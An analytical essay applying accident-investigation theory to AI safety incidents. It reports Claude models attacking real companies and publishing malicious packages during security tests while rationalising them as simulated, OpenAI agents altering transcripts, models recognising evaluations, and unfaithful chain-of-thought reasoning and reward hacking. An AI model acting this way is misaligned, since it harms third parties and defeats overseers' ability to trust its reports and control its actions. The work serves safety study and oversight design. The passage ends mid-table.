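No published account of the Replit deletion includes a log of the agent's commands. Anthropic had full logs when it discovered in July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. It gave two conflicting explanations of the break-ins in six weeks. On 30 July it mainly blamed a badly configured test environment, but on 9 September it concluded that the models' own conduct had been misaligned. Accident investigators have long disagreed in a similar way about pilots and nurses, and those in cognitive systems engineering usually prefer explanations like the one Anthropic gave in July.

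### Why accident investigators avoid blame

Woods, the physician Richard Cook and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker have all argued against closing an accident investigation once the person who made the last mistake has been found and disciplined. Dekker calls the thinking behind this practice the bad apple theory, which holds that the system is basically safe and that accidents happen because a few unreliable people work in it. If the theory is wrong, whoever replaces that person will face the same conditions. For example, firing the pilots who lost their altitude limits in the simulator would not have changed the software that deleted those limits. On this view, investigators should treat a finding of "human error" as the starting point of their inquiry.

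The rest of the inquiry follows the principle of local rationality, which holds that people do what makes sense to them at the time, given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention. The investigator has to reconstruct how the situation looked to the people in it, which is hard for anyone who knows how it ended. Cook argued that hindsight makes the danger look much more obvious than it was, and that calling one fault the root cause is arbitrary because accidents in complex systems need several faults at once.

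Blame also discourages people from filing the reports through which organisations learn about most near-accidents. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots. A pilot who reports an inadvertent breach of the rules within ten days normally escapes the penalty for it, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

Safety specialists call an arrangement like this a just culture. It excuses honest mistakes but not intended harm. A European regulation of 2014 protects aviation staff from punishment for actions that match their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Reason's culpability tree also separates out sabotage first. Someone has to decide which side of the line an act falls on, usually from evidence of what the person knew and wanted. Dekker thinks that who decides matters more than exactly where the line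 is.

### What the models had been told

All the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where to look for the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left the models with internet access.

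Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and reported three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator, it came across a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that this search had found nothing else as serious. The size of the search is reassuring, though a Claude reviewer may share blind spots with the Claude models it checks.

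Four models were involved, in seven runs that each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it recognised that the company was real, assumed that it belonged to the exercise and attacked it.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and through one of them the model reached a security company's database.
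- An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the machine, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognised the company as real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to give up, but the command for giving up did not work. It tried seven more times, and in the meantime broke into a third party's machine.

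Klein and colleagues would call this a failure of common ground, and the people caused it. They had told the models something false, and the runs included nobody a model could have asked about it.

Mythos 5 noticed signs that the internet was real. It wrote that one website "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing the package there would then be a real attack and not acceptable. It then persuaded itself that the internet was not real. It did not recognise the security certificates of the sites it visited, which were genuine, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged them. When security firms' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

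### One record, two explanations

| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure | "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment | A configuration error that exposed misaligned conduct |
| Why Mythos 5 carried on | It believed it was in a simulation | It read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and was willing to risk harm to finish the task |
| Why the research model stopped | It realised that the target was real, an encouraging sign about newer models | The same realisation, but stopping may have been a lucky outcome |
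| Main remedies | Sealed environments, monitoring, clearer prompts | Those, plus new training and new tests before release |

Between these dates, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the company's operational security and the models' alignment.

The July explanation is close to a textbook use of local rationality. The models' actions made sense given their goal and their false belief. Anthropic also appealed to a "blameless postmortem culture" and approached the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, rather than blaming Irregular. It did not excuse the models completely. It wrote that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed, and promised more training.

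By September Anthropic thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Other investigators could make the same mistake. To reconstruct a situation as the actor saw it, they need the actor's account, and in July the main source was the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked. Local rationality therefore also assumes honesty, which is half of the cooperation assumption. Investigators know that people's accounts are fallible and often self-serving, but they can usually assume that a surviving pilot held some belief about the situation and could roughly say what it was.

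Neither explanation implies that the models wanted to do harm. In September the company found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. It called the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Both are stable tendencies that the developers did not intend, so the models can be called misaligned. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 was also deceptive. When investigators asked whether its actions might be doing real harm, it admitted the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time if they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When pressed, it gave contradictory answers, so at least one answer in each such exchange was not an honest report of its beliefs. But the investigators found no evidence that it was aware of misleading anyone, and tools for reading its internal activity gave only weak evidence that it doubted its own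 account.

Both explanations come from Anthropic, which trained the models, and Dekker would not want the company to draw the line. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation lasting an initial eight weeks. In July, METR had set out what such an inquiry needs. The Decoder reports that investigators should be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and trace the behaviour to particular training runs. In late November, METR's list of updates included no findings on these incidents, but the list is incomplete, so this is weak evidence that METR had published none.

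### Putting the model back in the situation

French investigators established to the second what the Germanwings co-pilot did, but they could not find out what he would have done if the captain had stayed in his seat, or how often he would have turned back if the flight were repeated. With a model, investigators can cut a transcript at any point, change what the model has seen, let it continue, and repeat this many times. The resulting frequencies are evidence of the model's disposition that a single event cannot provide.

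Before changing anything, the September investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

Dekker would probably not accept this as proof of bias. He warns against judging pieces of evidence apart from the circumstances in which people met them, because a clue looks clearer on its own than it does in the middle of other work. Mythos 5 had been told that everything was simulated, and hours of work on a fictional company seemed to confirm it. Pilots who keep flying into worsening weather also explain away warnings that seem obvious afterwards.

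The experiments with edited transcripts are harder to rebut, because the model kept its context. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it said in about 11% of re-runs that its target might be real. Adding stronger signs of reality raised this to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of re-runs with or without them. If a false belief that the target was simulated had been driving its conduct, weakening that belief should have changed how often it went ahead. Only a line stating that the host was on the public internet made it abandon its route to publication every time, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22% of re-runs. "Recklessness" is a fair word for going ahead despite a serious possibility of harming strangers.

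Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It already accepted that the company was real, and a record showing that the business was years old hardly changed its behaviour. It acted against the company in 69% of unedited re-runs and 67% of re-runs with the record. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read without changing anything. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The transcripts of both models show an AI attacking a real company, but the re-runs show that Opus 4.7 responded to a lack of permission, while the other model needed to be certain that the company was real.

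The same method undercut the most hopeful finding from July, that the research model had recognised a real company and stopped by itself. When investigators replayed that moment for up to ten actions at a time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of attempts. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (0.945 to the twelfth power is about 0.51). If whatever kept it going once would keep it going again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. From the original record alone, investigators would have concluded that the model was more restrained than it usually is.

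### When the excuse is true

A model re-run from the middle of a transcript inherits a history of bad behaviour and may just continue it. Anthropic therefore also built complete re-enactments in which models started from scratch on a task they could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high because the program running the scenarios was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

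In every harmful run of the re-enactment, the model had said that at least part of its surroundings was fake, and it was right. In the real incident that excuse was false, and a re-enactment cannot reproduce this central fact. Some of the models may have been reasoning badly, and others may have correctly recognized a clumsy simulation and concluded that nobody could get hurt.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, worked on this problem after an incident of its own. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real volunteer's software project, using fake accounts to pressure the volunteer. AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, so the access was not a misconfiguration. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos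 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, compared what the model did with what it said in the same situation. They added facts to the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, showing that the volunteer was real and had nothing to do with the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. After sixteen edits, it still attacked in every sample. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

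This design avoids part of the difficulty. If Mythos 5 had privately dismissed the whole setting as fake, its answers should have shown this when it was asked, and mostly they did not. The experiment cannot rule out that the model treated the question as a test of its answers and the task as a game. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the gap, that the model's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

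A model's awareness of being tested can distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it otherwise would, because it expects no victims. A model that suspects its conduct is being examined may behave better, so its good behaviour deserves less weight. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their study because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, and they think this may be partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested. They advise counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right after an incident in which a model said the real internet was a simulation.

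### Is a disposition a bad apple?

From a systemic perspective, the September explanation looks like a step backwards. "Recklessness" and "biased reasoning" describe character, and Dekker has long complained that labels such as "complacency" restate what happened as if that explained it. Such labels also draw attention away from whoever left the internet open. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also argues for caution, because a harmful action is not enough to show that a model is misaligned, and when researchers have looked more closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations.

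But the bad apple theory is harmful because it ends the inquiry too soon. An airline did not form its pilot's character and can do little to change it, so once investigators have blamed the pilot, the airline can only replace him. A model's dispositions, however, come from decisions that its developer made and has on record, so the developer can ask which decisions were responsible. Investigators can then ask why those decisions made sense to the developers at the time, as Dekker asks about any act.

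The September investigators examined how Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one had practised on early versions of tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Staff worried that such tasks made the model lazy. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

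A follow-up experiment supports this. A copy of the model that split off midway through training and received more alignment tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, while the released model averaged 4.1. The comparison does not show that these tasks would have prevented the incident. Anthropic says it found no definitive root cause, as Cook would have expected.

Other contributing conditions are common in industrial accidents. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in use. When the company froze changes for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its production mix. It suspects that flaws of this kind taught models to pursue success by any available means. To test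 this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems.

The arguments for a no-blame approach also apply differently to a model. Mythos 5 has no licence to lose, so leniency towards it does not produce more honest reports. The engineers who chose between the two versions and the reviewers who dismissed the warnings still need protection, because they may withhold information if they fear blame. Calling a model's conduct reckless does not threaten them, as long as the company does not then look for someone on the staff to blame.

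Blaming a pilot protects the organisation, but blaming a model implicates the developer that made it. An explanation centred on a partner's misconfigured environment is therefore more favourable to the developer. There is no sign that Anthropic chose its July explanation for this reason, and it published the correction itself. Still, readers who distrust explanations that blame individuals should be about as wary when a developer blames the setting.

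Part of the objection still holds. Retiring Mythos 5 would probably not solve the problem, although Anthropic repeatedly describes that model as an outlier. In the re-enactments, all eight Claude models tested took severely harmful actions, and the lowest rate was 12%, for Claude Sonnet 5. In the British experiments, six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, two of them from OpenAI, frequently attacked despite saying that it would harm real people. A disposition this common looks more like a product of how companies currently train models than a flaw in one model.

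### Repairs that each explanation would have missed

If Anthropic had stopped at the July explanation, it would have sealed its test environments, monitored them in real time and told the models which systems were off limits. It expected the last measure to help a lot. But Mythos 5 crossed the limits in most runs of the re-enactments, even though they were stated. Reminders given in the middle of a run also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. A rule given at the outset, before the model has committed to a plan, may work better.

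The July promise of more training was general, but the later work led to three specific changes: restoring and expanding the tasks that reward a model for giving up, adding an unsolvable capture-the-flag exercise to the pre-release tests, and correcting a monitor that would have let the attack pass because of Mythos 5's stated reasons. Without these changes, the next model would have had the same tendencies when released to customers whose systems are intentionally connected to the internet.

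An investigation that blamed only the models' dispositions would have missed easier fixes. The early Opus 4.6 tried to stop eight times, and a working way to end the task might have prevented that incident. When investigators gave the research model a legitimate way to abandon a broken task, the model used it every time, within four turns of losing its target. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes another task that was accidentally impossible. In that case, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems.

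The company also asks partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"). A model can use a false statement of fact to explain away whatever it finds, whereas an instruction applies however the environment is configured. This change follows directly from local rationality, and it would help whether the model is honest or a motivated reasoner.

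Newer models have done better both in security exercises and on ordinary tasks. Anthropic gave models software and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated enclosure. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The company suspects, but has not confirmed, that the models differ mainly because flawed training tasks had taught some of them to cheat more than others. Newer models may also have done better partly because they are better at recognizing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's more recent models show more awareness that they may be undergoing an alignment test.

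## Drone teams with a misleading AI adviser and the bases of trust

People who work with an AI adviser usually have to decide on the spot whether to follow it, whereas investigators can replay a model's behaviour many times after an incident. The decision to follow an adviser depends largely on how far people trust it. Two drone experiments funded by a British defence laboratory measured how false advice from such an adviser affects groups of people.

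### Red frames and blue frames

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, gave 17 people virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone flying over open country. Objects appeared on the ground at regular intervals, and participants had two and a half seconds to press one button for a target or another for anything else. They then rated their confidence. An AI adviser put a red frame around each object it classified as a target and a blue frame around the rest. The experimenters told participants that the AI was there to help but was not perfect, and that the final judgement was theirs.

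The experimenters dimmed the light in half of the blocks to simulate night, and the results below come from those blocks. Each participant flew alone. Baker and colleagues later combined the recorded answers into every possible team of two, four, six and eight people, which gave 24,310 teams of eight. When the frame had the right colour, a majority vote of eight people was correct 99.0% of the time. When it had the wrong colour, the vote was correct 42.6% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

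| How a team of eight decides | Correct on all trials | Correct when the colour is false |
|---|---|---|
| One average member | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 42.6% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 91.1% | 54.4% |
| Brain signals only | 91.4% | 68.3% |
| Brain signals and confidence | 93.3% | 63.2% |
| The best member, picked in hindsight | 91.0% | 82.6% |

A cap of 32 electrodes recorded the brain signals. About a quarter of a second after the frame appeared, signals from the back of the head still differed between targets and other objects, even in people who then followed a false colour. Baker and colleagues conclude that these people had registered the object correctly and that the adviser misled them at a later stage. The researchers trained a program on each person's signals and let the programs vote in place of the people.

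This helped a good deal when the colour was false, but it did not beat the best member, although Baker and colleagues had predicted that it would. Combining the signals with people's own answers gave the best results overall but did worse than the signals alone when the colour was false. To choose the better method, a team would therefore have to know when its adviser was misleading it, and then it could just ignore the adviser.

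Baker and colleagues stress that they simulated more than 11 million team decisions, but these all came from 17 people, each of whom saw only about 25 false colours in the dark. The exact percentages could therefore easily change with other participants. The collapse of the majority vote is too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample.

### Why eight votes were no better than one

Voting works when team members err on different trials, because the members who are right can then outvote the others. An average member was right on 84.5% of all trials. If eight such people erred independently, their majority would be right about 98.6% of the time, but the simulated teams were right 89.4% of the time.

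The missing nine points come almost entirely from trials where the adviser's colour was false. The published averages imply that this happened on about 17% of trials. The team was wrong on 57% of those and 1% of the rest, so the false colours account for more than nine-tenths of its errors. The participants never spoke to one another, but they all saw the same frame, which pushed them toward the same answer at the same time.

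Larger teams did no better on those trials. Teams of two were right 46.5% of the time and teams of eight 42.6%. A vote amplifies whichever answer most people lean towards, and when the colour was false, most leaned towards the wrong one. The people in these teams were in a similar position to two copies of one AI model checking each other's work. Likewise, if three managers must approve a payment and all read the same AI-written summary of the invoice, their three signatures may represent only one independent judgement.

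Weighting the votes by confidence recovered only part of the loss, because confidence had become a poor predictor of accuracy. When the colours were false, even people who reported very high confidence were right only about 58% of the time.

### A slower adviser

A follow-up, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), compared two advisers, again in the dark. One coloured the frame at once and was right 78% of the time. The other waited about 1 to 1.5 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

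When the fast adviser was wrong, individuals were right 50.2% of the time, and teams of eight, with quick answers weighted more heavily, were right 74.1% of the time. When the slow adviser was wrong, individuals were right 61.1% of the time, teams of four 85.9% and teams of eight 100%. Adding brain signals raised accuracy to 81.8% for teams of eight with the fast adviser and to 92.8% for teams of four with the slow one.

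Baker and colleagues' explanation is that the delay let people form their own view before they saw the colour, so their errors were less alike. Because the advisers differed in both speed and accuracy, the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. But the delay is the likelier cause, because people followed the slow adviser's errors less even though it was usually right and they had more reason to follow it. The 100% figure needs more caution, partly because the slow adviser was wrong on only about 15 trials. Also, eight independent people who are each right 61% of the time would reach only about 73% by simple majority, so something else must have helped, perhaps the extra weight given to quick answers.

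A workplace can get some of this benefit without electrodes by asking people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. This isn't a complete defence, since the trivia players in Musaffar and colleagues' experiment answered alone first and the hostile assistant still lowered their scores.

In both drone experiments, the experimenters scripted the false colours. The adviser had no aim of its own, so it was unreliable rather than deceptive, although the papers call this condition deception. The results are good evidence of how people respond to false advice, but they don't show whether an AI model would give it. A deceptive adviser could probably do more harm with fewer lies. The scripted adviser was wrong on about one trial in six, often enough for an attentive operator to grow suspicious. A deceptive one could give correct colours for months and lie only about the one object relevant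 to its aim.

### Performance, process and purpose

The operators' trust was reasonable on average, since the colour was right about five times in six. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much misuse it, as the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did when they let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Too little trust makes people give up the system's benefits. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers.

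Lee and See sort the evidence for trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. People also infer one kind from another. An operator who watches a machine perform well may infer that its method is sound, and then infer from the method what the designers wanted.

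Lee and See adapted this scheme from research on trust between people, particularly a 1995 model by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. In that model, one person trusts another because of the other's ability, integrity (keeping to principles the first person accepts) and benevolence (wishing the first person well). Lee and See match ability to performance, integrity to process and benevolence to purpose.

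The last match is difficult because automation, as Lee and See recognised, "lacks intentionality" and so cannot be loyal or kind. They proposed that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, so an operator who asks about its purpose is asking what its designers intended. This was sensible for the automation of 2004, because engineers had written the rules. If the machine worked towards a goal they had not intended, somebody had made a mistake that another engineer could find by reading the rules.

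Developers do not write an AI model's aims in this way. They choose examples and rewards, and training produces a system whose behaviour fits them more or less well. Purpose can then mean either what the developers intended or what the trained system's behaviour favours. The developers of the fuel-saving copilot wanted it to fly the clearance, so an airline that investigated them thoroughly would find honest people with good intentions, but would not learn that the copilot's behaviour favours saving fuel.

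| Basis of trust | Nearest term in Mayer's model | Question about the drone adviser | What a misaligned adviser could still offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability | How often is the colour right? | A long and accurate record |
| Process | Integrity | How does it recognise a target? | A plausible account of its method |
| Purpose the designers intended | None | What did they build it to do? | The designers' sincere answer |
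| Purpose the system learned | Benevolence | Which outcomes does its behaviour favour? | Good behaviour wherever the two purposes agree |

The older model fits better here. Benevolence concerns the trustee's own motives, regardless of who trained or raised it. In an AI model, an analyst can treat benevolence as a stable tendency to favour the user's goals, without assuming the model has feelings. Integrity also covers honest reporting, which process leaves out. An AI agent that uses an excellent method and then misreports the result has failed on integrity. Whether an AI model's explanations are good evidence of its process is a separate difficulty.

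The split matters because people tend to believe what they hear about a system's purpose. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of an automated system's purpose had a high level of faith in it before they saw it work. They also report that trust based on an understanding of motives is sturdier than trust based on reliability alone. Users who mistake the developers' motives for the system's may excuse its failures for too long.

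### Three hundred clean tasks

When people can't observe an AI's purpose directly, they base their trust on its performance instead. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 300 tasks, drawn at random from its ordinary work, checks every result and finds no failures. An agent that failed on 1% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of such a record (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

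Now suppose that one task in 1,000 gives the agent an opportunity to misbehave, such as unlogged access to customers' payment details, and that the agent takes every such opportunity but does everything else perfectly. Its chance of a clean record over 300 tasks is 0.999^300, or about 74%.

The upper bound is still correct, since this agent fails on only 0.1% of tasks. But the bound limits only how often the agent fails, and this agent fails only where failure does the most damage. A company that gave it 100 tasks a day would give it an opportunity to do such damage about once every ten days.

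The same record is much better evidence against clumsiness than against selective behaviour. Suppose the company starts out 90% sure that the agent is flawless and gives one of the alternatives below a 10% chance.

| The alternative to a flawless agent | Chance of 300 clean results | The company's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at random on 1% of tasks | 5% | 0.5% |
| Defects on the one task in 1,000 that offers an opportunity | 74% | 7.6% |
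| Defects on the same tasks, but recognises tests | 100% | 10% |

A cautious employer would start with tasks that it considered too routine to cause harm. If the company had done this, those tasks might have contained no opportunities, and the selective agent would then have been certain to pass as well.

Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, describe a distinction from philosophy. Trust is justified if it rests on good evidence, and well grounded if it matches how trustworthy the trustee really is. Their example is a person who relies on forged performance reports. The selective agent's record is accurate, but the company's trust in it is also justified and badly grounded. Baltes and colleagues also criticise researchers who measure trust by how often programmers accept an assistant's suggestions, a measure that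 would make a selective agent look more trustworthy every week.

The obvious remedy is to test the agent by deliberately giving it opportunities to mislead, rather than waiting for them to arise in ordinary work. One well-made test would expose an agent that takes every such opportunity, provided the agent can't tell that it is being tested. The same condition applies to vetting insiders.

### Models that notice the test

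Lee and See pointed out that trust between people is symmetrical. Each person knows that the other is forming an opinion of them, and may behave well to improve it. They wrote that trust between people and machines lacked this symmetry. With current AI models, trust is at least partly symmetrical, because the models can infer that somebody is evaluating them.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which examines leading models before their release, reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that let overseers catch an AI agent's misconduct were weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, 2026, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote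 in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, let alone changed its behavior. In the worst case, though, a model would behave well whenever the thought of a test occurred to it. If that happened in 96% of episodes, only 12 of 300 tests would show how it behaves the rest of the time. If all 12 were clean, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misconduct at those times would be about 22%, rather than the 1% suggested by 300 clean results. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 is such a model, but its test results would look the same if it were.

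Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of a test affects what its models do. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which the model treated a situation as a test and this affected a real choice. They found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

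The objection is a good one, because awareness of a test can make a model behave better or worse than it otherwise would, and an evaluator has to know which in order to correct for the bias. Evaluators could learn more by giving a model versions of a task that differ only in how much they look like tests, and reporting how its conduct changes. If its conduct stays the same while its suspicion varies, the test results become useful again, however often the model thinks about tests.

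### Whether calibration is still the right goal

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers rely on trust calibration far too widely. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head. The tool was trustworthy on the question it answered, and the hiker's trust was well calibrated, but the hiker needed help with a different question, such as whether to wait, turn back or look for cover.

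Benk and Sokol think calibration suits small, well-defined problems. It assumes that someone can say which answers are correct, that this standard does not change, and that the options and goals are already settled. Many decisions that people now bring to AI models meet none of these conditions, and the AI may change what the user wants. Benk and Sokol would therefore have people and AI tools work out the uncertainties together, including what the goals are and which strategies to consider. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

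Their argument doesn't involve deception, but deception strengthens one of their points. A selective agent has no single level of trustworthiness for a user to match, because its behavior depends on the opportunity and on who is watching. Although the drone task was very small and well defined, with a right answer for every object, a false adviser defeated eight people at once.

A defender of calibration can reply that Lee and See allowed for this. They wanted trust to vary with the function and the moment instead of applying to the whole system, so a company could trust its agent fully with routine tasks and hardly at all with payment details. Calibration still seems right as a goal, since it is hard to see why anyone would want trust that does not match trustworthiness. But people usually learn how far to trust a system by watching its results, and that method fails for the rare tasks on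 which a misaligned agent would defect. For those tasks, the company has to consider what the agent could do with its access and limit the possible damage to what the company could withstand.

Benk and Sokol's alternative depends more on the AI being cooperative than calibration does. An adviser that only recommends a path can mislead the hiker about that path, but one that also helps settle the goals and options can leave out "turn back", and the hiker may never notice. If the AI is cooperative, this kind of help could be more useful than any recommendation. If it may be misaligned, the results for the slower drone adviser suggest that the hiker should write down what matters and which choices are open before asking the AI anything.

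## Reasoning models that omit their reasons and the need to observe

After writing down the options, the hiker would naturally ask the AI why it recommends the left path. The answer helps only if it is faithful, meaning it states the factors that produced the recommendation.

Designers of automation asked for something similar before language models existed. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that a machine partner needs two properties from the start. Observability means users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means they can easily redirect it when they see the need.

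Both were remedies for machines that displayed too little information. Christoffersen and Woods described joint systems that worked only because resourceful people made up for "uncommunicative and uncooperative machine agents". By "uncooperative" they meant hard to work with, since the machines had no aims of their own. The flight computer that deleted a pilot's altitude limits is a typical case. It held the information the pilot needed, and displaying the deletion would have solved most of the problem. A language model, by contrast, can generate an explanation of any action at whatever length the user likes, and an overseer can easily mistake these explanations for observability.

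### Three channels

An overseer can find out what a component is doing in three ways.

- The activity itself, such as the aircraft's height, the files an agent has changed, or a payment leaving an account.
- Traces that something else records, such as a radar track or a server's log of the commands it received.
- Self-report, which is what the component says about its own state, reasons or intentions.

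A traditional cockpit display relies mostly on the first channel, because engineers connect it to sensors and to the computer's settings. A screen showing an AI agent's summary of its own progress may look similar, but it relies on the third channel.

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is harder to classify as either work or a description of work. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing the steps, they are part of the work, and reading them is somewhat like observing it. If the model could have solved the problem anyway, the steps are closer to a description of work done elsewhere. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers monitor this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, and warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

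Users often don't see the reasoning text itself. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), users of OpenAI's reasoning models see only summaries. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summary may drop the hesitations and corrections an overseer would want to know about, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

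Traces also lose their value if the component can edit them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators worked mainly from transcripts and the agents' own written reasoning. METR, one of the two investigating organisations, found that the agents had altered a small part of those transcripts, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

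### The hint experiment

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models admit what influenced them, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The test does not rely on the model's word to establish the influence:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as having influenced it.
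4. Check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports an earlier finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not a sign of candour.

Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. After training with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, the models exploited the hints more often, but their reasoning disclosed this in less than 2% of cases. An overseer would most want to know about shortcuts like these, which training has made habitual.

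### Measurements from 2026

Chen and colleagues tested only two models, both now old. Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases, and the rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%.

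These higher figures do not show that models have become more candid. DeepSeek R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young thinks the difference probably comes from his blunter hints, his broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible changes to the model between the tests. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Scoring the same responses with a second method raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%, and one model's rate from 68% to 99%.

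The differences between kinds of hint are more informative.

| What the hint told the model | Influenced cases in which it acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
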